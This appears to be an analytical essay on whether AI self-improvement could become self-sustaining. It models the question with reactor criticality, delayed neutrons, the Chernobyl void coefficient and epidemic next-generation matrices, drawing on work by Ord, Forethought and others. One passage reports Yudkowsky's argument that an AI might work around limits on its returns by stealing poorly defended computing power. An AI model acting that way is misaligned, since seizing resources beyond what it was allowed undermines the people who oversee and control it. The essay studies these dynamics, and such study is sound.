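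The theorem is about where growth would end if it never met a limit, which can be a poor guide to what happens before then. Ord gives two loops to show how sharp the condition is. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The durations add up to infinity, so growth is not singular. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A, yet growth is singular. For anyone worried about the next few years, the first loop is still the more dangerous one. If it starts with A at 1, A has 620 digits after four trips, which take about two units of time. The second loop needs about 18 units to raise A by 20, and A would become infinite only after more than 100 units.

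So Ord's argument counts much more against literal infinities than against explosions. He makes a similar point himself, noting that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### Research loops from seconds to decades

AI can improve AI by several routes, whose generation times differ by a factor of many millions. The shortest and longest in the table are Ord's examples. The figures for training runs and hardware come from Chan and colleagues.

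| What AI improves | Rough length of one trip |
|---|---|
| The tools and instructions set up around a model | seconds |
| The method for training a new model | months (the training run alone can take three months or more) |
| The supply of chips and data centres | years |
| The basic method of making chips | decades |

Ord's example of the last is a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Further training of an existing model belongs between the first two rows and probably takes days or weeks.

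Chan and colleagues give two reasons to focus, in the near term, on an explosion driven by software rather than hardware. AI systems seem to be getting better at AI research quickly, and a company can use an improved system for that research almost immediately. One obstacle they list is slow processes, the most important of which is training runs. A company might avoid these by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much slow processes would limit progress.

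Their estimate of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months assumes that every gain in A immediately enlarges the AI workforce. (Solving the equation exactly, instead of adding up whole doublings, gives 15 months.) If the AI researchers instead always run on software that is three months old, and the starting pace and the rest of the equation stay the same, I roughly calculate that the tenfold speed-up takes about three years, or about 19 months if the lag is two weeks.

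The three-month lag delays the speed-up so much because new ideas become harder to find as soon as A rises, while the better researchers arrive three months later. With the lag, A has grown about a hundred-million-fold by the time progress is ten times as fast, compared with 360-fold without it. The returns to research would have to hold up over that entire range, which is much harder to believe. The original estimate needs only a small correction if companies can deliver most improvements through further training of existing models, but it is far too short if each improvement needs a new three-month training run.

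### Whether slow research steps act like delayed neutrons

Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from nuclear physics but doesn't discuss delayed neutrons. The comparison could be extended to them because loops vary in length. Quick improvements, such as better tools, would correspond to prompt neutrons, and improvements that have to wait for a new model to delayed ones. An AI loop would be "prompt" if the quick improvements could sustain growth without waiting for the slow ones.

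Suppose that a trip around the quick loop takes a week and a trip around the slow loop takes six months. In one research programme, each gain leads to a further gain 0.5 times as large through the quick loop and another 0.6 times as large through the slow loop, for a total loop gain of 1.1. A 1 per cent gain from a new model sets off quick gains of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which die out after bringing the total to about 2 per cent. Together, these gains contribute a gain of 1.2 per cent to the next model, so the gains grow by a fifth every six months and take 23 months to double in size. A second programme also has a loop gain of 1.1, so it is supercritical by the same amount, but all of its loop gain comes through the quick loop. This makes it prompt supercritical, unlike the first, and its gains double in size every seven weeks.

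So slow steps can, at least mathematically, restrain AI research in the way delayed neutrons restrain a reactor. Delayed neutrons are such a small share of the total that a reactor becomes prompt critical only 0.65 per cent past the threshold. In AI the slow share, and therefore the margin, is probably much larger. Anthropic informally estimates that the yearly gains from training and from later improvements are about the same size. Nobody has measured how the feedback divides between the quick and slow loops, but if they also contributed equally, the total loop gain would have to reach 2 before the quick loop alone reached 1.

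A reactor operator can't turn delayed neutrons into prompt ones, because the share of delayed neutrons is a fixed physical property of uranium, but AI researchers can do the equivalent by moving work from the slow loop to the quick one. If a week of further training came to produce an improvement that used to require a new model, a company's quick loop could become self-sustaining even though the total loop gain hadn't changed.

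However, quick research loops tend to run out of improvements. Ord considers an AI system that repeatedly redesigns its own tools while the underlying model stays the same. He expects some gains but thinks the process is very unlikely to take off, because tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. The gain from the quick loop would fall with each cycle until a new model made further improvements possible. In a pile, the prompt neutrons' contribution to multiplication doesn't fall this way from one generation to the next during a start-up.

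The comparison also assumes that AI progress can bypass the slow route. A neutron is either prompt or delayed, and prompt neutrons can cause further fissions before the delayed ones are emitted. If every important advance in AI required a long training run, no separate fast loop could become self-sustaining. The training run would set a minimum generation time, as in Ord's loops with trips of fixed length.

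Even then, slow trips would not guarantee the kind of control that Fermi had. A reactor's power rises smoothly because delayed neutrons arrive continuously, so its operators can watch it, whereas a training run delivers its gains all at once. Chan and colleagues allow that the difference in ability between successive models could grow even if long runs limited the rate of progress, and Ord warns that bigger jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. In the table of three-month trips above, the fifth model would be about 1,800 times as good as the fourth by whatever A measures, and there would be no intermediate model to test.

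Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. To tell whether the quick loop could sustain itself, a regulator would also need to know how much further improvement each gain produces through each loop.

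## Self-improvement that raises its own multiplication factor

The AI systems that AI research produces can change the research loop's multiplication factor, k, whereas the neutrons in a pile don't change the pile's k. Better AI systems can take over tasks that only people could do before. This raises a, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour, and therefore raises k = ra.

Suppose AI systems write the code for experiments, but people choose which experiments to run. If an improvement lets the systems write twice as much code on the same chips, research speeds up somewhat, and k already includes that effect. If the improvement also lets the systems choose the experiments, k itself goes up, and every later improvement adds more research than it would have before.

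Progress can also lower the multiplication factor, k, as in Forethought's example of a fixed stock of chips. The rest of this discussion covers periods when automation raises k faster than such bottlenecks lower it.

### One variable or two

A commenter on the published chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano objected to the comparison between piles with k at 0.999 and 1.001. A pile has two variables, the amount of fissile material and the number of neutrons. The fissile material sets k, and the neutrons multiply, but their current number doesn't affect whether the pile will eventually run away. In the simplest models of self-improvement, the commenter wrote, "we just have one variable: intelligence", and nobody can raise its multiplication factor by adding bricks, as they could with a pile. The commenter suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire either has enough heat to keep the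 reaction going or doesn't.

Heat makes wood burn faster, and burning wood gives off heat. A log also loses heat to the air, so a spark on it goes out, but a large enough flame produces heat faster than the log loses it. Whether the log catches fire therefore depends on the size of the first flame. In a subcritical pile with a fixed k, by contrast, a burst of extra neutrons dies away however large it is.

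The commenter was right that the number of neutrons doesn't set k, but the simplest models of self-improvement don't behave like fire either. In the standard research equation with full automation and a fixed stock of chips, r alone determines whether progress speeds up. The size of A makes no difference, like the number of neutrons in a pile. Fire is a better match for research that AI has only partly automated. There, a depends on A, so a good enough AI system could keep its own improvement going and a weaker one could not.

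### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eight years before the chat, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the quantity in dispute "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what an AI gets back when it puts its mental work into obtaining more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for thinking. He started with the Chicago pile as a simple process, and said in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy. He described k as the neutrons' "return on investment" and sketched what AI might look like at three values of k.

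In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Better performance takes exponentially more computation, so work w yields a gain of only log(w). If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy's roughly exponential growth suggests this has been the case for decades. AI then speeds up the economy gradually as it does more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even without slow steps such as building chip factories, because the AI can rewrite its own software or get hold of more servers.

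Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion depends on the AI improving its own ability to make improvements. He argued that people have built on farming, science and computers but have never been able to use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so its growth should be far faster than human growth. The fizzle calculation leaves this out because it assumes the return stays at log(w) however capable the AI becomes.

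Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against the fizzle. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also provides little evidence about feedback, because natural selection does not use brains to design better brains. The fossil record therefore can't show whether a better designer finds the next improvement more easily.

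Human prehistory may contain a loop that did strengthen itself. A commenter on the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano summarized anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that growing cultural know-how favoured genes for bigger brains and better social learning, which in turn let people build up more know-how. If Henrich is right, people have turned knowledge into better brains, though only at the pace of natural selection. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought this explained why humans came to dominate other animals so abruptly. In his view, a species can go a very long time without accumulating culture, but once it can accumulate even a little, the process soon accelerates. Barnett did not expect a repeat with AI, because he thought a system slightly better than people at accumulating culture would add to an economy that already does so rather than start a separate civilization. His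 argument is weaker for systems that can also improve their own design, which Henrich's early humans could do only through their descendants.

Yudkowsky also noted that when someone inserts a cadmium rod into a pile, "the bricks will not try to shove the rod back out". A rational agent, by contrast, tries to get around whatever limits its returns, and he thought an AI might steal poorly defended computing power, depending on its goals. He therefore thought the problem was more like economics, which studies investors looking for the best return, than physics. Automation can raise k without any AI system aiming to, but an AI that sought out chips would be raising k on purpose.

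### A toy model of a self-strengthening pile

The simplest way to add this kind of feedback to a pile is to let k rise with the number of neutrons, N. The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real pile or AI company. Let

k = k0 + cN

where k0 is the multiplication factor when there are hardly any neutrons and c is the amount that each neutron adds to it. A source supplies S new neutrons per generation. The population is steady when each generation is as large as the last, so that N = S + (k0 + cN)N, or

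cN² − (1 − k0)N + S = 0

This quadratic equation has no real solution if 4cS is larger than (1 − k0)². With k0 at 0.9 and c at 0.001, that happens once S exceeds 2.5, and the population then grows without limit.

| Source S | Steady level without feedback | Steady level with feedback | k at that level | Rise in steady level per unit of extra source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.3 | 0.911 | 13 |
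| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 0.928 | 22 |
| 2.4 | 24 | 40 | 0.940 | 50 |
| 2.49 | 24.9 | 46.8 | 0.947 | 158 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 50 | 0.950 | no limit |

At the tipping point the pile holds 50 neutrons, only twice as many as it would without feedback. In a pile with a fixed k, the number of neutrons would have grown without limit as the pile approached its threshold.

At the tipping point, k is only 0.95. One extra neutron causes k new fissions and slightly raises k for all the other neutrons, so its total effect on the next generation is k0 + 2cN, which reaches 1 when N is 50. Anyone who measured the average k and waited for it to reach 1 would react too late. The same applies to AI research, because k = ra leaves out the effect of better AI on a. The broader measure of feedback that Cunningham and colleagues use would include it.

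Growth is slow at first after the pile passes the tipping point. Suppose the pile has settled at 40 neutrons with the source S at 2.4, and the crew raises S to 2.6. The population takes about 160 generations to grow from 40 to 60, about 60 more generations to reach 100, where k is 1, and only about 20 more to pass 1,000. Until the population reaches 60, the crew can bring it back to 40 by returning S to 2.4. Between 60 and 100, the crew must cut S below 2.4, and beyond 100 the growth continues even if they remove the source entirely.

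A single burst of neutrons can have the same effect. If S stays at 2.4, a burst that raises the population from 40 to 55 dies away, but one that raises it to 65 starts runaway growth. Here the pile behaves like the log, so the commenter is right to prefer fire.

With such a pile, Fermi's method of forecasting the threshold would give the crew false confidence. Suppose S is 1 and the crew raises k0 by adding bricks. The last column below gives the threshold forecast by a straight line through each value of 1/N and the one above it.

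| k0 | Steady level N | 1/N | Forecast value of k0 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.1 | 0.195 | |
| 0.85 | 7.0 | 0.143 | 0.988 |
| 0.90 | 11.3 | 0.089 | 0.982 |
| 0.93 | 20.0 | 0.050 | 0.969 |

The pile runs away at a k0 of 0.937, when N is only 32. The forecasts improve, but they all place the runaway too late, and the last one overestimates the crew's remaining margin by more than a factor of five. At Chicago the curve bent the other way, and Fermi's forecasts were too early.

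Some warning signs remain. Near the tipping point, the response to a small increase in the source grows without limit (last column of the first table), and so does the time the pile takes to settle. If the crew squared this response, took the reciprocal and plotted it against S, the points would lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 2.5. But they would have to know the form of the feedback to choose that plot, and test the pile with very small steps, because a step larger than the remaining gap to 2.5 would set off the runaway.

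### The void coefficient at Chernobyl

Some real reactors have had feedback of this kind. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. The European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics* explains that steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces, so boiling increases reactivity. Higher power makes more steam, which raises k and increases the power further.

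Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient measures how much reactivity changes as steam's share of the coolant changes. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revision of its advisory group's 1986 report, gives calculated values for the RBMK. With fresh fuel, each extra percentage point of steam lowered reactivity by 0.00013. Once the reactor had settled into its regular refuelling pattern, each point raised reactivity by 0.0002 to 0.00025. Losing all the water would then have raised reactivity by four to five times the delayed neutrons' share of all fission neutrons. A rise equal to that share is enough to make a critical reactor prompt critical. The design documents, however, gave the coefficient as negative in both conditions.

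A reactor with a positive void coefficient can still be stable, because power also affects reactivity in other ways. The power coefficient combines all these effects. In normal operation, the RBMK's fast power coefficient was negative, so a rise in power tended to correct itself. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the void coefficient at the time of the accident was so strongly positive that it overwhelmed the other effects.

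The IAEA group explained why the feedback had become so strong. The designers had allowed plants to remove fixed neutron absorbers from the core as the fuel burned, which made the void coefficient more positive and very sensitive to the position of the control rods. At the time of the accident, the absorbing rods left in the core amounted to less than the required minimum. The cooling water was also entering the core close to its boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

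The group blamed the emergency rods as well as the voids. The rods had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered, which briefly raised reactivity in the lower part of the core. The group concluded that the attempt to shut the reactor down just before the final surge "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". In the calculations, the reactivity added by the rods and the extra boiling together was enough to produce a severe surge.

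Unlike the toy pile, a working reactor already runs at a k of 1. Once its power coefficient is positive, even a small rise in power keeps growing unless the control rods counteract it, whereas the toy pile can absorb a small rise without running away. The RBMK also had no fixed equivalent of c. Its feedback changed from damping to amplifying as the fuel aged and the rods moved, so operators could not infer from months of stable operation that the reactor would stay stable.

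The steam feedback is reversible, at least while the reactor is intact. If the power falls, water replaces the steam and the extra reactivity disappears. AI systems that have learned to do a research task, however, can still do it when progress slows.

### How quickly automation strengthens the loop

In the toy model, k depends on the current number of neutrons, which corresponds to the growth rate of A. Automation, however, depends on how good AI systems are, and therefore on A itself. The toy pile can stay below its tipping point indefinitely if nobody strengthens the source, but a research programme's k may keep rising as long as A does, because each improvement may let AI systems do more of the research. If r is above 1 and AI systems can eventually take over enough of the tasks, k will pass 1 even if outside inputs never grow faster than they do now.

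The amount of warning depends on how much a rises with each doubling of A. The table uses the standard equation with r at 1.5, λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and outside inputs growing at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year. At the start, a is 0.4 and A is growing at a steady rate of about threefold a year. From then on, a rises by a fixed amount whenever A doubles. The loop can sustain itself once a reaches two-thirds. The rates of automation are invented.

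| Rise in a per doubling of A | Time until k reaches 1 | Improvement in A by then | Growth rate of A at that point (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6 years | about 100 million-fold | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 years | 40-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 years | 6-fold | 1.1 |

With the slowest automation, A's growth rate more than doubles over twelve years, which would give the long and visible approach that Christiano expected. With the fastest, A's growth rate is only 14 per cent higher when k reaches 1 than at the start, and ordinary fluctuations could hide that change. If a keeps rising at the same rate until AI does all the research, A would reach infinity about three and a half years after k passes 1, compared with about 21 years in the same equation with k held at 1.01.

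Subcritical multiplication counts against the claim in Grace's summary that little happens before the threshold, but its full effect appears only after growth has had time to settle. If automation raises k slowly, growth can partly keep up and observers will notice the threshold approaching. When k rises quickly, growth falls far behind, and the period before the threshold can be almost as quiet as Yudkowsky suggested.

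Only people who measure progress alone would find it hard to notice. In the fastest case, a rises by two-thirds while the growth rate of A rises by 14 per cent. A company that tested how much its research sped up when it used more AI labour would see the change well before it showed in the algorithms. In the slow case, the returns to research would have to hold up through a roughly 100-million-fold improvement, and they might fall too far for the loop ever to sustain itself.

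ESRogs, a commenter on the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, argued that when AI suddenly leaps ahead on one task, another task becomes the bottleneck, so overall ability rises smoothly unless AI leaps ahead on every task at once. Tadepalli's central estimates point away from gradual change, implying that each doubling of efficiency more than halves the share of research tasks that only people can do, but they are based on very few long tasks.

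Both could be right, because the share of tasks that AI can do is not the same as a. If a few human tasks delay all the others, a can stay low while AI does nearly everything else, then rise steeply as AI takes over the last of them. Anyone who estimated k from the share of automated tasks would overestimate it for years, and might have stopped trusting the estimate by the time it became accurate.

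## Coupled loops in software, chips and the economy

AI can help people improve AI software, design faster chips and manufacture more of them. It can also earn money that companies spend on this work. Each of these feedback loops may be too weak to sustain itself, but together they could be self-sustaining. The multiplication factor used so far describes only one loop, so it can't show this combined effect. Epidemiologists have a method for the same problem in diseases that infect several kinds of host.

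### The next-generation matrix

Malaria spreads from people to mosquitoes and back to people. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz showed in 1990 how to find the threshold for such diseases using a table called the next-generation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average number of new cases of type i that one case of type j causes. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains to newcomers why a single number calculated from this table, its spectral radius, determines whether an outbreak grows.

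Suppose a disease has two types of case:

| | Caused by one type 1 case | Caused by one type 2 case |
|---|---|---|
| New type 1 cases | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| New type 2 cases | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A case of either type causes, on average, 0.7 new cases of its own type and 0.4 of the other, or 1.1 in all. If cases could cause only others of their own type, the disease would die out. Because they also cause cases of the other type, 100 cases lead to 110 new ones, then 121, then 133.

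The columns of a matrix don't usually add up to the same number, so the general method is to look for a mixture of cases that keeps its proportions from one generation to the next. Here, 50 cases of type 1 and 40 of type 2 cause 55 and 44 new ones, so the whole mixture grows by a factor of 1.1. This factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The matrix has a second eigenvalue, 0.2, which affects how quickly an unbalanced outbreak settles into the 5 to 4 mixture. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The outbreak grows if the spectral radius is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

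Subcritical multiplication explains how two chains that would each die out alone can keep each other going. One type 1 case leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3, type 1 cases, including itself, before that chain dies out. These cause 1.3 type 2 cases, whose own chain reaches a total of 3.3 before dying out. Those type 2 cases then cause 1.7 new type 1 cases. Health workers could stop the outbreak by cutting either kind of cross-infection by 40 per cent, much as bed nets reduce the infections that mosquitoes pass to people. If each type 1 case caused 1.05 further type 1 cases, however, the outbreak would grow even without cross-infection.

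The k of a real reactor is also an eigenvalue. A fast neutron near the edge of the core is more likely to escape than a slow one at the centre, so physicists sort neutrons by energy and position and calculate how many of each kind are produced by each kind in the previous generation. Once the mix of kinds has settled, k is the factor by which the whole population is multiplied each generation. A pile can therefore be critical even if no part of it would be critical alone.

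### Chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three loops. In the first, AI develops better software. In the second, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the third, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. The note, which its authors call rough, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress once AI has fully automated the work, if people don't act to slow that progress.

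| Loops | Estimated chance of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 per cent |
| Chip technology alone | 65 per cent |
| Chip production alone | 80 per cent |
| Software and chip technology | 75 per cent |
| All three | 90 per cent |

The chip-technology estimate starts from an r (the returns to research effort) of about 5 in recent decades. Forethought lowers this to 3 because people's work is only about 60 per cent of the input to chip research. It then doubles the figure, since better chips allow companies to train more capable AI as well as run more copies, and cuts it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and that any improvement in robot design raises it further.

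Forethought has reason to be more confident about the loop whose r is closer to 1. The r of 4 is projected from the history of a technology that many experts think is approaching fundamental limits, while doubling the number of factories needs raw materials but no new discoveries. The 80 per cent estimate assumes robots that can do all the physical work, so it is not a forecast of when this loop might start.

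Forethought combines the loops by adding their r values. This works because AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. Suppose 1 per cent more AI labour eventually makes software 0.6 per cent better and chips 0.6 per cent better. AI labour then rises by a further 1.2 per cent, although either loop alone would fade. In matrix form, all four entries are 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2. Adding is correct only if each loop helps the other as much as it helps itself. In the disease example, adding 0.7 and 0.6 would give 1.3 instead of the true 1.1, because the cross-infection is weaker.

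The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent loops, the chance that at least one of the first two could sustain itself would be about 82 per cent, and the chance that the two could do so together would be at least as high. Forethought gives 75 per cent for the pair because it expects the r values to be high or low together. If extra computing power does little to make AI more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker, and if extra intelligence does little for research, all three are. This correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than the separate estimates suggest.

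A limit on chip production could stop an intelligence explosion that needs the chip loops, just as bed nets can stop an outbreak that needs mosquitoes. If software could sustain the explosion by itself, the limit might slow it but would not stop it.

### Feedback through the whole economy

Forethought's note relied on then unpublished mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. They later developed a fuller model with Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Each research sector in the model faces diminishing returns, as in the standard research equation, but research and automation in one sector also make research in other sectors more productive.

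Without AI, the main feedback in this economy is that part of its output becomes new machines and buildings, which raise output again. These have diminishing returns, so growth stays steady. AI adds a technological feedback, in which better software and chips provide more AI labour for research on both, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more chips and research. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns. In Cunningham and colleagues' restatement of the mathematics, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of feedbacks exceeds 1.

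Checking whether an economy meets the condition requires only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the model, reports that if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches just 13 per cent.

A simplified calculation, which is an illustration and not their own equations, shows how the figure can be so low. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, a 1 per cent rise in AI labour raises the labour input in every sector by f per cent. If r is 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for technology in the rest of the economy, software then improves by f per cent, chips by 5f per cent and other technology by 0.32f per cent.

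Labour earns 60 per cent of income, so output rises by 0.6f per cent directly and by another 0.32f per cent through the better technology. Part of the extra output goes into machines and buildings, which earn the other 40 per cent of income. This multiplies the total gain by 1/(1 − 0.4), bringing it to 1.53f per cent, and companies increase their spending on chips in proportion. Together, the gains from software, chip quality and chip spending raise AI labour by 7.53f per cent.

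| Where AI does the tasks | Contribution to the total of 7.53 |
|---|---|
| Software research | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5.00 |
| Other research | 0.53 |
| Production of goods and services | 1.00 |

The total feedback, 7.53f, reaches 1 when f is 13.3 per cent. Chip research accounts for two-thirds of this feedback, so the low threshold depends mostly on decades of unusually high returns in one industry. If r for chips fell to 1, the threshold would rise to 28 per cent.

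Below the threshold, the economy behaves like a subcritical pile with a neutron source. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and that another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive.

Their best-known result concerns uneven automation. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. In the illustration above, full automation of software contributes exactly 1, and the other sectors add 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research. The 5 per cent is enough to push the total past the threshold only because software already reaches it alone. If r for software were 0.6, the same automation would give a total of 0.93 and no explosion.

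### Automation against bottlenecks

The six-year simulation and the 13 per cent threshold both leave out bottlenecks. If AI can do 13 per cent of the tasks in a sector, the model implies that adding enough AI labour can raise the sector's output without limit, even while people still do the other 87 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues regard bottlenecks as important and call the resulting fall in the returns to AI labour "endogenous dampening". Suppose AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks, each task starts with the same amount of labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At first, 1 per cent more AI labour raises the total labour input by 0.2 per cent, which is above the threshold of 0.133. Once AI labour has doubled, a further 1 per cent raises the total by only 0.11 per cent, which puts the economy back below the threshold.

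Faster automation can prevent this. To keep the effect at 0.2 per cent, AI in the example must be able to do 26 per cent of tasks by the time its labour has doubled, 33 per cent when it has grown fourfold, and half when it has grown sixteenfold. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI labour grew at that pace, the share of tasks AI can do would have to rise from a fifth to half in a little over two years, or sooner if software also improved.

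Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is mathematically correct, but it means that a forecaster can't tell whether growth will be explosive from the share of tks AI does today, as they could without bottlenecks. They need to know how fast that share will rise, including in work outside software, where nothing in the model guarantees any particular pace.

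### Three channels in one condition

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI capability in particular. They write ε for an elasticity, so that ε(Y,C) is the percentage rise in output Y when capability C rises by 1 per cent. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, T the computing power for training, D the data, X the computing power for experiments and K the computing power that runs AI researchers. AI progress then sustains its own acceleration if the sum of three terms exceeds 1:

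core loop = ε(Ȧ,C) ε(C,A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

indirect economic loops = ε(Y,C) [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

direct economic loops = ε(C,A) ε(Y,C) [ε(Ȧ,X) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

The core loop is the research loop by itself. The indirect loops run from capability to output and from output to bigger training runs and more data, which raise capability again. The direct loops also pass through output, which funds computing power for research. Dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) allows for ideas getting harder to find. The formula assumes that ε(Ȧ,A) is below 1, that the indirect loops are not self-sustaining alone, and that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output.

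Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 1, a 1 per cent gain in A raises a capability score by 6 per cent, and each 1 per cent on the score raises research effort by 0.1 per cent. The core loop then contributes 0.6. Suppose each 1 per cent on the score also raises output by 0.05 per cent. If training computing power affects the score as strongly as A does, and data play no part, the indirect loops contribute 0.3. If computing power accounts for half of research effort, the direct loops contribute 0.15. The total is 1.05, which is above the threshold even though the core loop alone is well below it. If each 1 per cent on the score raised output by only 0.04 per cent, the total would be 0.96.

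So a small change in ε(Y,C) can determine the outcome, and economists know little about its size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI never affected output, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the core loop would remain.

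Y can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company, which makes the loop look much stronger. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and a company with more money can buy more chips immediately. Cunningham and colleagues say effects of this kind are already self-evident. But one company can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, while the industry can get many more only if manufacturers build more factories. Most of the companies' spending also comes from investors rather than revenue, and investors may pay for chips long before AI earns the money, or stop paying while AI is still improving.

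The indirect loops don't pass through A. Even if AI never found a better algorithm, it could in principle earn enough to pay for ever larger training runs, each producing a more profitable system. Arguments that focus on whether AI can do AI research leave out this route.

### Where the matrix misleads

An entry in the epidemic matrix is a number of people, while an entry of 0.5 in the AI matrix might mean that 1 per cent more chips makes software improve 0.5 per cent faster. Percentages of chips and software can't be added to give a number of offspring, so a spectral radius of 1.1 in the AI matrix does not mean that everything grows by 10 per cent in each round.

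Even in epidemiology, the value of the threshold number depends on how it is calculated. *The Failure of R0* gives an example in which adding equal numbers of new infections and deaths to an equation leaves the course of the epidemic unchanged. If infected people cause two new infections a year and stay infectious for one year on average, the usual calculation gives a reproduction number of 2. Adding five infections and five deaths a year for each infected person lowers it to 1.17. Both numbers are above 1, and any such calculation puts the threshold in the same place. In the two-type disease, the factor is 1.1 per generation but 1.7 per full trip through the other type. Two groups that report different spectral radii for AI research may therefore be describing the same system.

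The entries also change. *Structure of epidemic models* specifies that epidemiologists calculate them for a population in which everyone is still susceptible. As people recover and become immune, each case causes fewer new ones. If each case caused two at first, it causes one once half the population is immune. AI's entries can rise as well as fall, and they need not move together, so the loop that contributes most this year may contribute little later.

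The spectral radius also leaves out time. Brouwer distinguishes the strength of an epidemic from its speed, which depends partly on how long people stay infectious. Similarly, the speed of growth in a pile depends on both k and the generation time.

The same applies to accelerating growth. If a quantity's yearly increase is proportional to its 1.05th power, it reaches infinity after 1/(0.05g) years, where g is its initial growth rate. Algorithmic efficiency that began by tripling every year would take about 18 years. An economy that began by growing at 3 per cent a year would take 667 years, and after ten years its growth rate would be only 3.05 per cent. Economists could not detect that change, although the economy would be supercritical the whole time.

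Human population growth may be a real example. According to Forethought, the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 660 years to double again, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion around 1960. More people meant more farmers and more inventors of better farming methods, so r was above 1 on average. For most of that time, growth was still too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

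If AI research passes the threshold only when the loops through chips or the economy are included, the delays in those loops limit how fast growth can be, just as delayed neutrons limit how fast a reactor's power rises. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large through software and 0.3 times as large through new chip factories. The software loop multiplies every gain from new chips fivefold, so each trip through the factories returns 1.5 times the gain that started it. If a trip takes four years, the gains double about every seven years.

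Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that explosive growth close to the threshold may take many decades to unfold, although the same model also produces their six-year singularity.

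## Sudden assembly and abrupt increases in AI research capacity

Reactor operators can tell when they are approaching the threshold because they add reactivity in small steps and let the neutron count settle after each one. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, has to pass the threshold before the reaction has time to respond. Whether AI research would give the kind of warning that reactor operators get depends partly on how quickly companies add research capacity compared with how quickly the research loop grows.

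### Assembly time and growth time

Assembly time is how long people take to raise k from below 1 to its final value. Growth time is how long the reaction then takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as two. If assembly is much slower than growth, the reaction becomes visible while k is still rising, whereas if assembly is much faster, k reaches its final value before the reaction has changed much.

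A crew starting up a reactor keeps k so close to 1 that the reaction grows slowly, whereas the material in a weapon must be far above that threshold when the reaction begins. If the material comes together too slowly, a stray neutron can start the reaction early, and the heat blows the material apart before most of the energy is released.

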